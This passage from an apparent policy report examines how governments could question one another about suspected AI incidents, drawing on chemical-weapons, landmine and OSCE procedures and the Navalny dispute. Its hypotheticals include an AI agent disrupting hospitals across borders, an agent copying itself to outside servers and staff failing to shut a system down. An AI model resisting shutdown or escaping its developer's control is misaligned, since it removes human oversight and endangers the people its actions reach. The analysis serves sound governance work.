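Nearly every case lacked data, most often material that developers hold, such as interaction logs, internal safety assessments and records of how staff handled warnings. The researchers doubt that companies would share this material with a registry unless the law required them to. Public incident databases depend on English-language media and so miss much of the world. In the espionage case, Anthropic was the developer, detector, investigator and publisher, and outsiders could not verify its main claims. Even combined data from every developer would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists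 and media auditors found by other means. There is also no standing record of which countries could cope with an AI incident, whereas 196 states report their health response capacities to the World Health Organization every year.

A government that only suspects an incident will therefore rarely be able to complete the eight steps. The criteria are useful for deciding what kinds of event matter internationally, but a state should not have to address all of them before asking for an explanation.

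### The hospitals, step by step

At step 1, the traffic points to an AI agent, but an ordinary program might produce the same pattern, so confidence is low. The case continues while B, C and D look for better evidence, most of which is in A. Step 2 is straightforward if the agent belongs to a private laboratory. Step 3 depends on whether the laboratory can stop its agent, which only the laboratory knows. In the case of the agent that attacked a volunteer, Gomez and colleagues assumed that the developer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the agent's operator. B, C and D would do better to ask A than to assume an answer.

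At step 4, failures in three hospital networks within 30 days under similar traffic probably share a technical cause, so the assessors count the harm together. They can do so only if the three governments have shared information. Step 5a is easy to settle because disrupting hospitals counts as damage to infrastructure and may also cause physical harm. If patients died, the harm is at least severe and the case escalates at step 5b. If the hospitals only postponed appointments, the case may stay at level 3, but it then escalates at step 6 because harm is confirmed in more than one country.

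The result is less clear if only B is affected. Step 6 still leads to escalation as long as the disruption continues and only A can stop the agent. But suppose the disruption stopped by itself after a day and the hospitals recovered fully. Step 7 would no longer apply, and step 8 would lead to an alert only if B had narrowly avoided severe harm from a weakness that other systems may share. Otherwise the assessors would discard the case, even though B would still have good reason to ask A what happened and whether it could happen again. The bar for asking should therefore be lower than the bar for an international response.

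### Harm without a clear origin, and danger without harm

Visible harm across a border is the easiest ground to show, but it gives little indication of where the incident began or which state can explain it. In the Claude Code case, a victim state could have asked the United States what Anthropic's records showed and asked China about the group behind the operation, without accusing either government. It is reasonable to require the asking states to show some technical link to the requested state and to state honestly how strong that link is. A link far too weak to justify a countermeasure may still be enough to ask that state to check what certain machines did at certain hours.

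A suspected loss of control inside a laboratory is a harder case because there is no victim and no traffic. B's only evidence may be a leaked message or the sudden resignation of several engineers. A can reply that nothing crossed the border, which is probably a valid answer under the general duty of due diligence. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that immediate escalation is still justified, because the time for intervention is short and no single actor can see the whole course of events.

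A specific report that staff tried to shut a system down and failed should be grounds for asking, but a rumour that a model behaved strangely should not. Laboratories deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a right to ask about every odd result would produce many pointless requests. Keeping the question narrow would largely address this concern. The asking state could ask whether the developer can still stop the system and whether any copy has left its control. The other state can answer both parts without revealing how the model works.

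### The challenge inspection and its filter

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a higher bar for inspections than for questions. A party may request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another party's territory, to resolve a question of possible non-compliance. The request must include all appropriate information behind the concern, and parties must not make unfounded requests. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks that the request meets the formal requirements.

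The Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, then has up to 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead if 11 members withhold theirs. Trapp (2019) points out in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that other Council decisions on matters of substance need two thirds. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, an inspection instead needs 30 of 51 votes to proceed. If a council is divided, the choice between these two rules may well decide whether an inspection takes place.

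Under the Convention, the Council also reviews afterwards whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. The Council holds no comparable vote on questions. But when a state sends a question through the Council, the Council informs all the parties, so a silly question may embarrass the government that asked it.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even when states suspected violations. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), written after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, still called such a request "uncharted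 territory".

This record suggests that requesting a challenge inspection is too risky politically. If inspectors find nothing, the requesting state looks foolish and a guilty one may look innocent. The accused government may also demand an inspection in return. The right may still be useful, since the threat of an inspection may have deterred violations that nobody can count. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* reports that John Bolton, then a US undersecretary of state, credited private consultations and several visits by invitation with resolving some doubts.

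The record also doesn't show that the filter works, because the Council has never had to decide within 12 hours whether a request was abusive. Its members might vote with their allies. Trapp describes how chemical weapons use in Syria and in Salisbury, England, polarised the organisation's decision-making bodies after its compliance procedures had worked well for years. A vote on an AI incident in the United States or China could divide governments in the same way.

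For AI incidents, it seems sensible to keep the political risk of asking a question low and to separate questions clearly from demands for inspection. Without a council to vote on requests, an AI procedure could require a minister to sign each one and state the facts behind it. It could bar a second request on the same facts unless the first answer was inadequate, and let the requested state decline a plainly frivolous question if it gives written reasons to all participants. These rules would give other governments a basis for judging a request, though they would not stop a determined propagandist.

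### Whether to disclose the evidence

Suppose an engineer tells B's embassy that the laboratory's agent copied itself to outside servers, or B's intelligence service intercepts a message to that effect. B has a serious suspicion but cannot show where it came from. The Future Society reports that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and litigation. It recommends that lawmakers protect whistleblowers who report AI hazards and void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to prevent reports to the competent authorities. Such protection would help an engineer who goes to A's own regulator, but one who goes to a foreign government might be prosecuted.

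The case for requiring B to disclose its evidence is strong. A cannot search for what B refuses to describe, and other governments cannot tell a reasonable question from a speculative search for information. Secret evidence can also be wrong. In 1993 the United States insisted, based on intelligence it did not publish, that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and a search in a Saudi port found none.

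Opponents of a duty to disclose argue that it could endanger sources. If only three people knew about the copied agent, almost any detail could identify the engineer. A dishonest laboratory may also learn from the disclosure which logs to delete. Intelligence services would probably refuse to cooperate with a strict rule, so the best-informed governments would be the least likely to ask for an explanation.

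The better rule is probably to require B to tell A which system it is worried about, roughly when the event happened and why it matters to B, but not how B found out. B could share more of its evidence with a small group of governments. The United States did something similar in 1993, when it showed satellite images of North Korean nuclear sites to the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which then backed a demand for access.

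Sometimes even the particulars would expose the source. B could then ask a broader question, such as one about all unauthorised connections from the laboratory during a certain month. A would have less information to work from and more reason to suspect B of searching for wrongdoing without specific evidence, so B should expect a more general answer.

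## How several states ask together

The three governments whose hospitals failed could write to A separately or together. If they write together, they can first compare what they know. B's logs may show when the traffic arrived, C's which addresses it came from, and D's what the program did once it was inside. Combined, the logs may show one agent moving from network to network, which none of the three could have seen from its own logs.

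Comparing evidence can also guard against a mistake about the origin. Suppose each of three governments has a one-in-five chance of mistaking traffic from elsewhere for traffic from A. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are misled is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But the chance stays near one in five if the same thing could mislead all three, such as an attacker routing all the traffic through A or a security company's report that they all rely on. A joint request is therefore more convincing if it states which findings each government reached separately.

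A joint request is also harder for A to refuse. Few people will notice if A ignores a letter from one small country, but ignoring a letter from three offends three governments, which will compare whatever A tells each of them. Asking together matters most to the weakest of the three. If D borrows money from A and runs its ministries on A's cloud services, it may not dare to write alone. Signing with two others gives it some protection, especially if B is an important customer of A, but A can still punish D later and give another reason.

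In some procedures the number of supporters also determines whether anything can happen after a bad answer.

A joint letter takes time, however, because three foreign ministries have to agree on the text. They also tend to drop any question that one of them finds awkward. B may be unable to show C the intelligence behind its suspicion. While an incident is still going on, B should probably send A its own short request to preserve the logs, and leave the fuller questions to the joint letter.

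### Parallel letters, co-sponsors and meetings

The simplest method is for B, C and D to send A identical letters on the same day. Legally these are three requests, so A owes three replies and each government judges the reply it receives. A can satisfy D privately and leave B and C more isolated. But if C withdraws under pressure, the other two requests stand.

Alternatively, one state can submit a request that others co-sponsor, as 45 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 2021 when they questioned Russia over the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A then owes the whole group one answer. The group needs to settle beforehand who decides whether that answer is good enough. It is safer to let any co-sponsor pursue the matter, because if all of them must agree to do so, A only has to win over one.

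A meeting of all the parties to an agreement can also adopt the request as its own. This gives the request the most authority and protects D best, because D is one of dozens of states behind it. B also can't drop the request in exchange for a private favour. But meetings are slow to convene, and if they decide by consensus, A or any one state friendly to it can block the request.

### Article 8 of the Mine Ban Convention

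The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, has a detailed procedure for moving from a question to an investigation. The text is in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, published by the UN's mine action service. Article 8 works as follows:

1. One or more parties send a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, with all appropriate information. They must refrain from unfounded requests, but nobody screens what they send.
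2. The requested state has 28 days to provide, again through the Secretary-General, all information that would help to clarify the matter.
3. If it does not reply, or the requesting state finds the reply unsatisfactory, the requesting state may take the matter to the next regular meeting of the parties. Until a meeting convenes, either side may ask the Secretary-General for his good offices, meaning informal mediation.
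4. The requesting state may also propose a special meeting. If at least one third of all parties favour it within 14 days, the Secretary-General convenes it within a further 14.
5. The meeting, regular or special, decides whether to take the matter further. If it needs more clarification, it authorises a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. A majority of the parties present and voting is enough for both decisions.
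6. After the mission reports, the meeting may ask the requested state to take measures by a set date. If there is no consensus, this needs a two-thirds majority.

The Convention has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), so calling a special meeting takes the support of 54. A majority of the parties, or 82, must attend for a quorum. If only 82 attended and all of them voted, 42 votes would be enough to send a mission, so calling the meeting can take more support than winning the vote. A state willing to wait for a regular meeting can get its case onto the agenda alone.

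If each stage takes its full time, a special meeting opens eight weeks after the request. The mission then gives at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. The host must admit the mission to all places under its control where relevant facts might be found, but may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment, constitutional rights or the experts' safety. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. All parties share the cost, so a poor country can ask without having to pay for the mission.

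Article 8 lets "one or more" parties ask for an explanation, but a request from twenty has the same deadline and voting rules as a request from one. Extra signatories help only by bringing the group closer to 54 supporters or to a majority. They can also be a disadvantage, because nationals of the states that request a mission may not serve on it. This matters little for landmines, since many countries have experienced deminers. But if every country with a strong AI institute signed a request for an AI mission, the rule could exclude most of the people able to read the logs.

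### Thailand's request to Cambodia

The Delegation of Thailand (2025) told the other parties that nobody had used Article 8 until 2025. Thailand made its request on 24 July of that year, the day border fighting broke out with Cambodia, after mines had injured Thai soldiers. According to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the letter notified the Secretary-General that Cambodia had violated the Convention and asked Cambodia to clarify the incidents. Because the letter combined an accusation with a question, Cambodia could hardly concede any fact without appearing to admit a breach. On 22 August, the ministry sent another letter with evidence on four incidents between 16 July and 12 August.

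Cambodia replied that the mines were old and that nobody had planted new ones. According to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*, Thailand objected that this did not address the specific incidents. On 1 December Thailand said it was dissatisfied, asked about two more incidents and submitted evidence from third parties, including observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

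Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, spoke on 5 December at the regular meeting of the parties, held in Geneva the same week. *Evidence Confirms Landmines along Thai-Cambodian Border Were Newly Planted by Cambodia* (2025), from Thailand's Public Relations Department, reports his statement that seven soldiers had each lost one or both legs. He said that the ASEAN observers had confirmed the mines were freshly laid, and that a video showed Cambodian personnel training to lay PMN-2 mines. If the observers were right, mines left from earlier conflicts cannot explain the injuries. The video is weaker evidence because it would show that Cambodian personnel trained to lay such mines, but not who laid these ones.

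Sihasak asked for the Secretary-General's good offices to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. His speech did not call for a vote, although a majority could have authorised a mission without Cambodia's agreement. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) lists 114 parties as present, so 58 votes would have been enough even if all had voted. Thailand may have doubted it had the votes, or may have preferred a mission that Cambodia accepted.

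Cambodia answered that it had laid no anti-personnel mines since joining the Convention and called for a cooperative, evidence-based investigation, according to the *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8* (2025) from the Cambodian mine action authority (CMAA). Cambodia could have invited a fact-finding mission at any time, without a vote, but does not appear to have done so. AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to Ottawa Convention* reports that Cambodia had proposed joint demining with Thailand in clearly demarcated border areas. Demining makes the border safer but may also destroy evidence of when the mines were laid.

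The meeting "took note" of a UN briefing and of both sides' views, and its final report records no decision to investigate. According to a summary by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, only Thailand, Cambodia and the UN official who gave the briefing spoke on the request, and the two countries each used two rights of reply. The committee that promotes compliance had spoken to both governments, but Cambodia has a seat on it until the end of the December 2026 meeting. The committee on mine clearance handled a similar conflict of interest more carefully. Thailand chaired it, but Britain presented the committee's analysis of Cambodia's request for more time to clear mines.

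Fighting resumed within days and lasted until a ceasefire on 27 December. In February 2026 Cambodia again denied laying new mines and pointed to contamination from past conflicts (AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026)). Thailand repeated the charge at the UN General Assembly in September (Thai PBS World's *Thai envoy urges Cambodia to honour ceasefire, stop border provocations*). At the next meeting of the parties, on 3 December 2026, Cambodia rejected it again and demanded neutral use of the Convention's procedure (CEN's *កម្ពុជា បដិសេធការចោទប្រកាន់ដដែលៗរបស់ថៃ* (2026)). The Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, still describes mine use on this border as reported but unconfirmed (The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026)).

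It's impossible to know whether a joint request would have done better. Other governments may have found the evidence unconvincing or been unwilling to take sides between two countries close to war. But a question from only one side of an armed conflict is easy to treat as part of the conflict. Co-signatories with no stake in the border dispute would have made that harder, and would have given Thailand some idea of whether it could win a vote.

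### The Vienna and Moscow Mechanisms

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states and normally decides by consensus, but two of its human-rights procedures do not require it. The states accepted both procedures as political commitments, not as treaties.

The first is the Vienna Mechanism of 1989, which is separate from the Vienna Document on military activities. Any participating state may put written questions to another about human rights there. The original text set no deadline for the reply, but the states agreed on four weeks in 1990 and cut this to ten days in 1991. The asking state may also request a meeting between the two governments, normally held within a week, and may bring the case before all the other states.

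The Moscow Mechanism of 1991 adds outside experts. The requesting states first ask, through the OSCE's human-rights office in Warsaw, whether the other state will invite a mission of experts. If it does not invite one within ten days, a requesting state with the support of at least five others can start a mission of up to three rapporteurs, independent experts who establish the facts and report on them. If a state believes there is a particularly serious threat to human-rights commitments, it can start such a mission with the support of at least nine others, without first asking for an invitation.

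The requesting states choose one rapporteur from a standing list. The requested state may choose a second, and those two choose a third. If the requested state declines, the first rapporteur works alone. The rapporteurs have only a few weeks to report. The requested state cannot block the mission, but it can keep the rapporteurs out of the country. Turkmenistan did this in 2003 after ten states started a mission, and the rapporteur wrote his report without going there.

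### Fifteen questions to Russia over Chechnya

On 30 August 2018, fifteen states used the Vienna Mechanism to question Russia about reports of abductions, torture and killings in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia, including a campaign against gay men. Russia replied, but the fifteen judged that it had not answered the substance of their questions. On 1 November, sixteen states started a mission under the Moscow Mechanism's rule for particularly serious threats, which requires at least ten states.

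They chose Wolfgang Benedek, an Austrian professor of international law. Russia did not appoint a second rapporteur and did not help him visit Chechnya. He instead interviewed victims and witnesses, spoke to organisations and journalists who had followed the cases, and compared their accounts with earlier reports by international bodies. In December he reported that the evidence confirmed grave abuses, including torture and extrajudicial killings, and that those responsible went unpunished. He recommended a new and effective investigation.

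The report did not lead to a credible Russian investigation, but it gave other governments an independent account of the facts, which they would not have had if Russia had been able to veto the mission. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the unlawful detention and torture of one of the victims, Maxim Lapunov. The judgment supports Benedek's findings but did not result from his mission, because Lapunov's case relied on Lapunov's own evidence.

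Benedek could investigate without access to Chechnya because victims and witnesses of the abuses had left and could talk. An AI incident may leave far fewer such witnesses. In the hospital case, a rapporteur shut out of A could examine the hospitals' machines, question former employees of the laboratory, and ask network companies in other countries for their records. This might show that the agent came from A, but probably not what instructions it had or whether the laboratory could still stop it.

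### How much support should open the next stage

Suppose that B, C and D have asked their question and received a poor answer. The table shows how different rules would apply to their next step. For rules that depend on the number of member states or the number attending, it uses the Mine Ban Convention's membership and its 2025 attendance.

| Rule for the next stage | What B, C and D still need | What can stop them |
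|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The agreement of every other party, including A | An objection from any party, including A |
| Consensus without the requested state | The agreement of every party except A | An objection from one ally of A |
| Majority of those voting, with 114 votes cast | 55 more votes | 57 votes against |
| One third of 162 parties | 51 more supporters | Too few replies in favour |
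| Six states, after a refused invitation | 3 more supporters | Failure to find those 3 |
| Ten states, for a particularly serious threat | 7 more supporters | Failure to find those 7 |

Under a consensus rule, the suspected state can block the request if it has a vote, and so can any single ally. A majority vote gives the request more authority, since A cannot easily dismiss it as the work of a few enemies. But B, C and D would have to persuade dozens of governments that have no hospitals at stake and may depend on A for chips or computing power. A rule requiring only a fixed number of states to support the request would spare them most of that lobbying.

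The effect of a fixed number depends on how many states join the agreement. Ten supporters would be most of the members in an agreement with 12 parties, but a small minority in one with 162. If the threshold is a fraction, the number of supporters required rises with membership. With a threshold of one third, B, C and D could open the next stage themselves in an AI agreement with nine parties, but would need 27 more supporters if it grew to 90. A new agreement might therefore begin with a fraction and switch to a fixed number once it has more members.

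A rule could also count only injured states as supporters. If it required three, and the agent had disrupted hospitals only in B, B could not reach the next stage, however serious the harm. The Moscow Mechanism does not require supporters to have been injured, and none of the sixteen states that acted over Chechnya had to show any injury.

The number of states required should probably rise as the steps become more intrusive. One state should be enough for a question, which A can answer with little effort. A small fixed number could start an expert report that doesn't require entry. A mission with a right to enter the laboratory could reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses, so a majority vote is more reasonable for that step. A low threshold for the expert report would also save time, since a special meeting under Article 8 might not open for eight weeks.

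### Joint requests as a political weapon

Low thresholds are open to the objection that blocs will use them against their rivals. Cambodia made a similar complaint about Thailand, even though Thailand had asked alone. AKP's *Cambodia Warns Against Actions Undermining Ottawa Convention Principles* (2025) reports that Cambodia urged the parties at the Geneva meeting not to exploit the Convention. AKP's *Cambodia Disappointed at Thailand’s 'Serious Breach' of Ottawa Convention Principles* (2025) reports that two days later Cambodia's representative said Thailand was using mine incidents to justify "aggressive measures" against Cambodian civilians. Thailand's foreign minister, however, argued that an impartial mission would take the politics out of the dispute.

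The OSCE's membership shows why the objection is serious. The European Union's 27 members can supply ten states on their own, while Russia and its five partners in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of former Soviet republics, make six at most. Although the same rule applies to everyone, only one side can use the fast route whenever it likes. In an AI agreement, allies of the United States could repeatedly question Chinese laboratories while leaving American ones alone. A majority rule would have the same problem, since it would favour the largest group.

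But choosing whom to investigate doesn't determine what the investigation finds. Western governments decided that Benedek would examine Chechnya, yet his findings depend on the testimony he collected, and Russia could have appointed a rapporteur to test it. Bias in which states are asked for explanations is a good reason to ask more of them, but it doesn't show that a particular answer was adequate.

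An AI procedure could make abuse harder by requiring supporters from at least two regions, or by requiring each supporter to answer the same question about its own laboratories by the same deadline. The second rule would make governments think before they signed, and would give A something in return for its answer. The regional rule is riskier, because A may have enough influence outside B's region to prevent any state there from signing. Even without the regional rule, B, C and D would benefit from a supporter on good terms with A, whose signature would be harder to dismiss than several more from their own allies.

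## What makes a response sufficient

Someone has to decide whether a reply is good enough, no matter how many states sign the request. A reply can fulfil the requested state's duty, satisfy the states that asked, or be true, and any one of these can hold without the other two.

In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations about 12,000 pages declaring that it had no weapons of mass destruction. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles, so the main claim was true. But the declaration was still insufficient. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council that it was mostly a reprint of older documents, with no new evidence to settle the open questions.

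A false answer can be persuasive. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 convinced many scientists there that tainted meat had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Four years later, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was to blame.

A state can also meet its obligations even if no one learns what happened. When Cuba suspected in 1997 that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest over the island, the United States produced the flight manifest and argued that the plane's herbicide tanks would have been full of fuel. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports that the officials who ran the consultation reached no definitive conclusion about the pest but agreed that the process had met the requirements of the Biological Weapons Convention.

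In the hospital case, D might need A's loans and so declare itself satisfied with an answer it doesn't believe. A procedure can oblige A to explain itself, but D's acceptance would not make the explanation true.

### The wording of two treaties

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to provide "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and to explain how the information answers it. A state therefore can't just send documents and leave the reader to find the answer.

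Under Article IV.C of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state asked for clarification must provide it within 48 hours, but the text sets no standard for the clarification's quality. The treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Test-ban treaty, Article IV.C |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anything the asking state believes raises doubt about compliance, or a related ambiguous matter | Anything that may cause concern about a breach of the basic obligations |
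| Deadline for a direct request | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Required content | Sufficient information and an explanation of how it resolves the matter | The clarification |
| Longest time through the Executive Council | 12 days, with a day each way for forwarding | 96 hours, with a day each way for forwarding |
| If the asking state is dissatisfied with an answer obtained through the Council | Further clarification, possibly with an expert report, then a special session of the Council | Further clarification, then a special meeting of the Council |

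The test-ban deadline can be short because the question is simply whether a nuclear explosion took place. The treaty's network of detectors also gives every party data to compare with the answer. The questions in an AI procedure would be more complicated, and no network records what AI agents do. A draft AI treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposes five days, which falls between the two periods.

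Both texts leave a lot undefined. Article IX doesn't specify who decides whether a direct reply is sufficient, whether a state may withhold secrets, or whether it may answer on the condition that the states that asked provide information. Under the test-ban treaty, parties should, "whenever possible", make "every effort" to clarify a concern before they request an inspection. Chalmers and Wingo doubt that governments would agree on what either phrase means. A working group began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 but shelved them a year later.

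Neither clause encourages a state to admit an accident. A nuclear experiment meant to stay below the threshold of an explosion could exceed it unintentionally, and a government that admitted this would be confessing to a breach. A government would be in a similar position if an AI laboratory in its country lost control of an agent during a test.

### Forty-five states question Russia

Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk on 20 August 2020. After two days in hospital in Omsk, he was flown to Berlin, where German experts concluded that someone had poisoned him with a Novichok nerve agent, a type first developed in the Soviet Union. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took its own samples in Germany, and that laboratories in the Netherlands, France and Sweden confirmed the finding.

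Russia used Article IX first. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reports that Russia asked Germany for all the information the German government had on the case. Russia later called a German reply from October 2020 unsatisfactory.

On 5 October 2021, Bulgaria (2021) told the OPCW's Executive Council on behalf of 45 states that Russia had given no credible explanation, and that they knew of no Russian investigation. The OPCW's experts had identified the type of poison, but had no mandate to find out who had administered it or where it came from. Britain submitted four questions for the group the same day:

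1. What had Russia done about the incident in light of its obligations, including its duty to enforce the ban in its own law?
2. What were the results and conclusions, and how did Russia explain the OPCW's findings about the nerve agent?
3. What further steps did it plan?
4. What was the state of its cooperation with the OPCW, and why had it not accepted the standard terms for a visit by the organisation's experts?

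None of these questions addressed whether the Russian state had poisoned Navalny. Meier and Kelle (2021) saw this as a way for Russia to save face by treating the poisoning as a crime its police had failed to solve. The Hill's *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (2021), an opinion article, called the questions weak and predicted they would not hold Moscow accountable.

Asking about the investigation was sensible because Russia could answer without confessing to anything. But some of the states that asked undermined this approach by announcing their own conclusions. When the United States backed the request, it said Russian agents had poisoned Navalny, and the UK government (2021) said there was no plausible explanation other than Russian responsibility. Russia could reasonably doubt that anything short of a confession would satisfy them.

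### Russia's reply and its own questions

Russia replied on 7 October, eight days early. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021) consists of a three-page note and 231 pages of attachments. In the note, Russia answers none of the four questions. It demands answers from Germany, France and Sweden by 16 October and asks the OPCW's secretariat for video recordings of the sampling in Berlin.

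The two sides described the attachments differently. Meier and Kelle list OPCW correspondence, previously confidential exchanges between governments, news articles and parliamentary questions from the German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Germany said the file "does not contain any answers to the set of questions".

Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, said the first attachment made perfectly clear what the authorities had done. According to *The Navalny Case* (Shulgin, 2021), police had interviewed 230 people, collected more than 100 items, watched hours of security footage and ordered at least 20 forensic studies, and the 64 biochemical tests had found no trace of organophosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents. If the attachment contains these details, Germany went too far in saying there were no answers at all. But they don't explain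 why laboratories abroad had found a nerve agent.

In Russia's view, there was no poisoning to explain. The Omsk doctors had saved Navalny's life, found no poison and thought a metabolic disorder had lowered his blood sugar. The substance had appeared only in samples tested abroad, so Russia wanted to know where, when and how it had got into them. Its police had found no sign of a crime that would justify opening a criminal case, and the governments that claimed to have evidence would not share it, although Russian prosecutors had sent eight requests for legal assistance to Germany alone.

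Russia therefore asked who had accompanied Navalny to Berlin and what part his colleague Maria Pevchikh, a British citizen, had played. It asked about chemical traces on a water bottle that Russia said she had bought at the airport, and why nobody had given the bottle to Russian investigators. It also asked why the OPCW and Germany had concealed the sampling mission from Russia, and why Russian specialists could not have the chemical formula.

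On the visit by OPCW experts, Russia said it had proposed a joint study of the remaining Omsk samples at an OPCW-certified laboratory in St Petersburg, using the organisation's equipment, but the secretariat had refused to work jointly. Russia argued that the Convention sets no standard terms for such visits, and said it no longer trusted the secretariat to work alone, particularly after the OPCW's report on the attack in Douma, Syria.

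### Why neither side accepted the other's answers

Britain, Germany, France and Sweden answered Russia's questions on 18 October. Germany said the bottle came from Navalny's hotel room, the traces on it matched those in his samples, and no German official had been on the plane. Britain pointed to press reports about Pevchikh's work for Navalny's anti-corruption organisation. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021) reports that Germany also said it had already given "fully sufficient information" about the chemical, and that Russia had all it needed to investigate.

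The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), published on 2 November, calls the replies "bereft of substance". It accepts that they arrived within the treaty's time limit, although Russia had demanded them two days sooner.

Russia's strongest complaint is that it was not given the nerve agent's formula. Shulgin said the secretariat had referred Russia to Germany, as the owner of the report, and Germany had referred Russia back to the secretariat. Governments have good reason not to circulate the structure of a new nerve agent, but that reason is weaker when the state asking is the one they believe made it.

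On 15 November, in its *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (Russian Federation, 2021), Russia quoted Article IX's standard of sufficiency to the four governments and repeated its questions. Two weeks later the United Kingdom (2021) applied the same standard to Russia, telling the annual conference of the parties that Russia's reply had "made no attempt to answer the four questions" and did not resolve the doubts behind them. It also found it incredible that Russia could not investigate the poisoning of a Russian citizen on Russian soil, when Russian doctors had had full access to the patient and could have taken the same kind of samples.

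Britain was right that Russia did not need foreign help to describe its own inquiry. Russia might have needed foreign laboratory data to explain the chemical finding, but not to list its next steps. But a direct exchange under Article IX could not settle who was right, and neither side went on to use the Executive Council's clarification procedure. Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* records no official investigation or resolution of the Navalny case by December 2021, and Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024.

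### Six tests

The treaty wording and the Navalny exchange suggest six tests for an answer. The requirement to meet a deadline comes directly from the treaties. An answer that skips questions or stays vague can hardly be "sufficient", and Iraq's declaration shows why it must also give others something to check. The requested state has to explain how its information resolves the doubt, so it must address the evidence that caused the doubt.

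In practice, a correction often resolves the concern, although Article IX does not mention corrections. In 2003 Britain reported that informal questions to other parties had resolved some of its concerns. Some governments had invited British officials to visit a facility, and others had submitted a revised declaration.

| Test | What the answer should do | Russia's reply of 7 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
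| On time | Arrive by the deadline, with a date for anything still missing | Passed |
| Answers each question | Take the questions one by one | Disputed |
| Specific | Give dates, places, numbers and names of systems | Passed in part, if the attachment contains Shulgin's figures |
| Open to checking | Identify records, people or samples that outsiders can examine | Weak; Russia offered only joint tests on its own premises |
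| Consistent with known evidence | Account for the facts that the asking states already have | Failed; Russia suggested that the substance entered the samples abroad but did not show how |
| States cause and correction | Say what went wrong and what has changed | Gave a medical cause, but no correction because Russia denied the poisoning |

Anyone who reads a reply can tell whether it came on time, answered the questions and gave specific details. A reply that fails on any of these points should count as insufficient even if it later proves true. Otherwise a government could answer "nothing happened" and wait to be proved right.

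Judging whether an answer is consistent with the evidence needs more care, because the asking states may have the facts wrong. China's denial in the *Yinhe* affair contradicted American intelligence and turned out to be correct. An answer should therefore pass if it gives reasons for rejecting the contrary evidence. If the reasons seem poor, the asking states should first ask a further question about that evidence.

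The wording of the question also limits what these tests can achieve. In October 2023 Germany and six other states asked Russia whether it had "used riot control agents in combat operations" in Ukraine, which the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. Russia replied that it had not, which answered the question as asked but gave nobody anything to check. A better question would have listed the reported incidents and asked which units were present and what they were carrying.

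### Four difficult answers

The Corfu Channel judgment gives little protection to a state that says only "We do not know", even if that is honest. A's government should say which records it examined, which it could not find, whom it asked and when it will write again. A reply with these details would fulfil the duty for the time being. Some gaps will be permanent. Britain acknowledged in 2003 that complete assurance was sometimes impossible because accurate information about past activities no longer existed. If the laboratory never kept logs, A can't produce them, but it can say who decided not to keep them and require the laboratory to keep them from now on.

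A government that answers "it is classified" may have real secrets to protect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, the inspected state may prevent disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the Convention, but must still make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. A similar rule for questions would let A withhold the design of a military system as long as it said whether the system was running, whether it had outside connections and whether anyone had since stopped it. A could also show more to a few officials from the requesting states.

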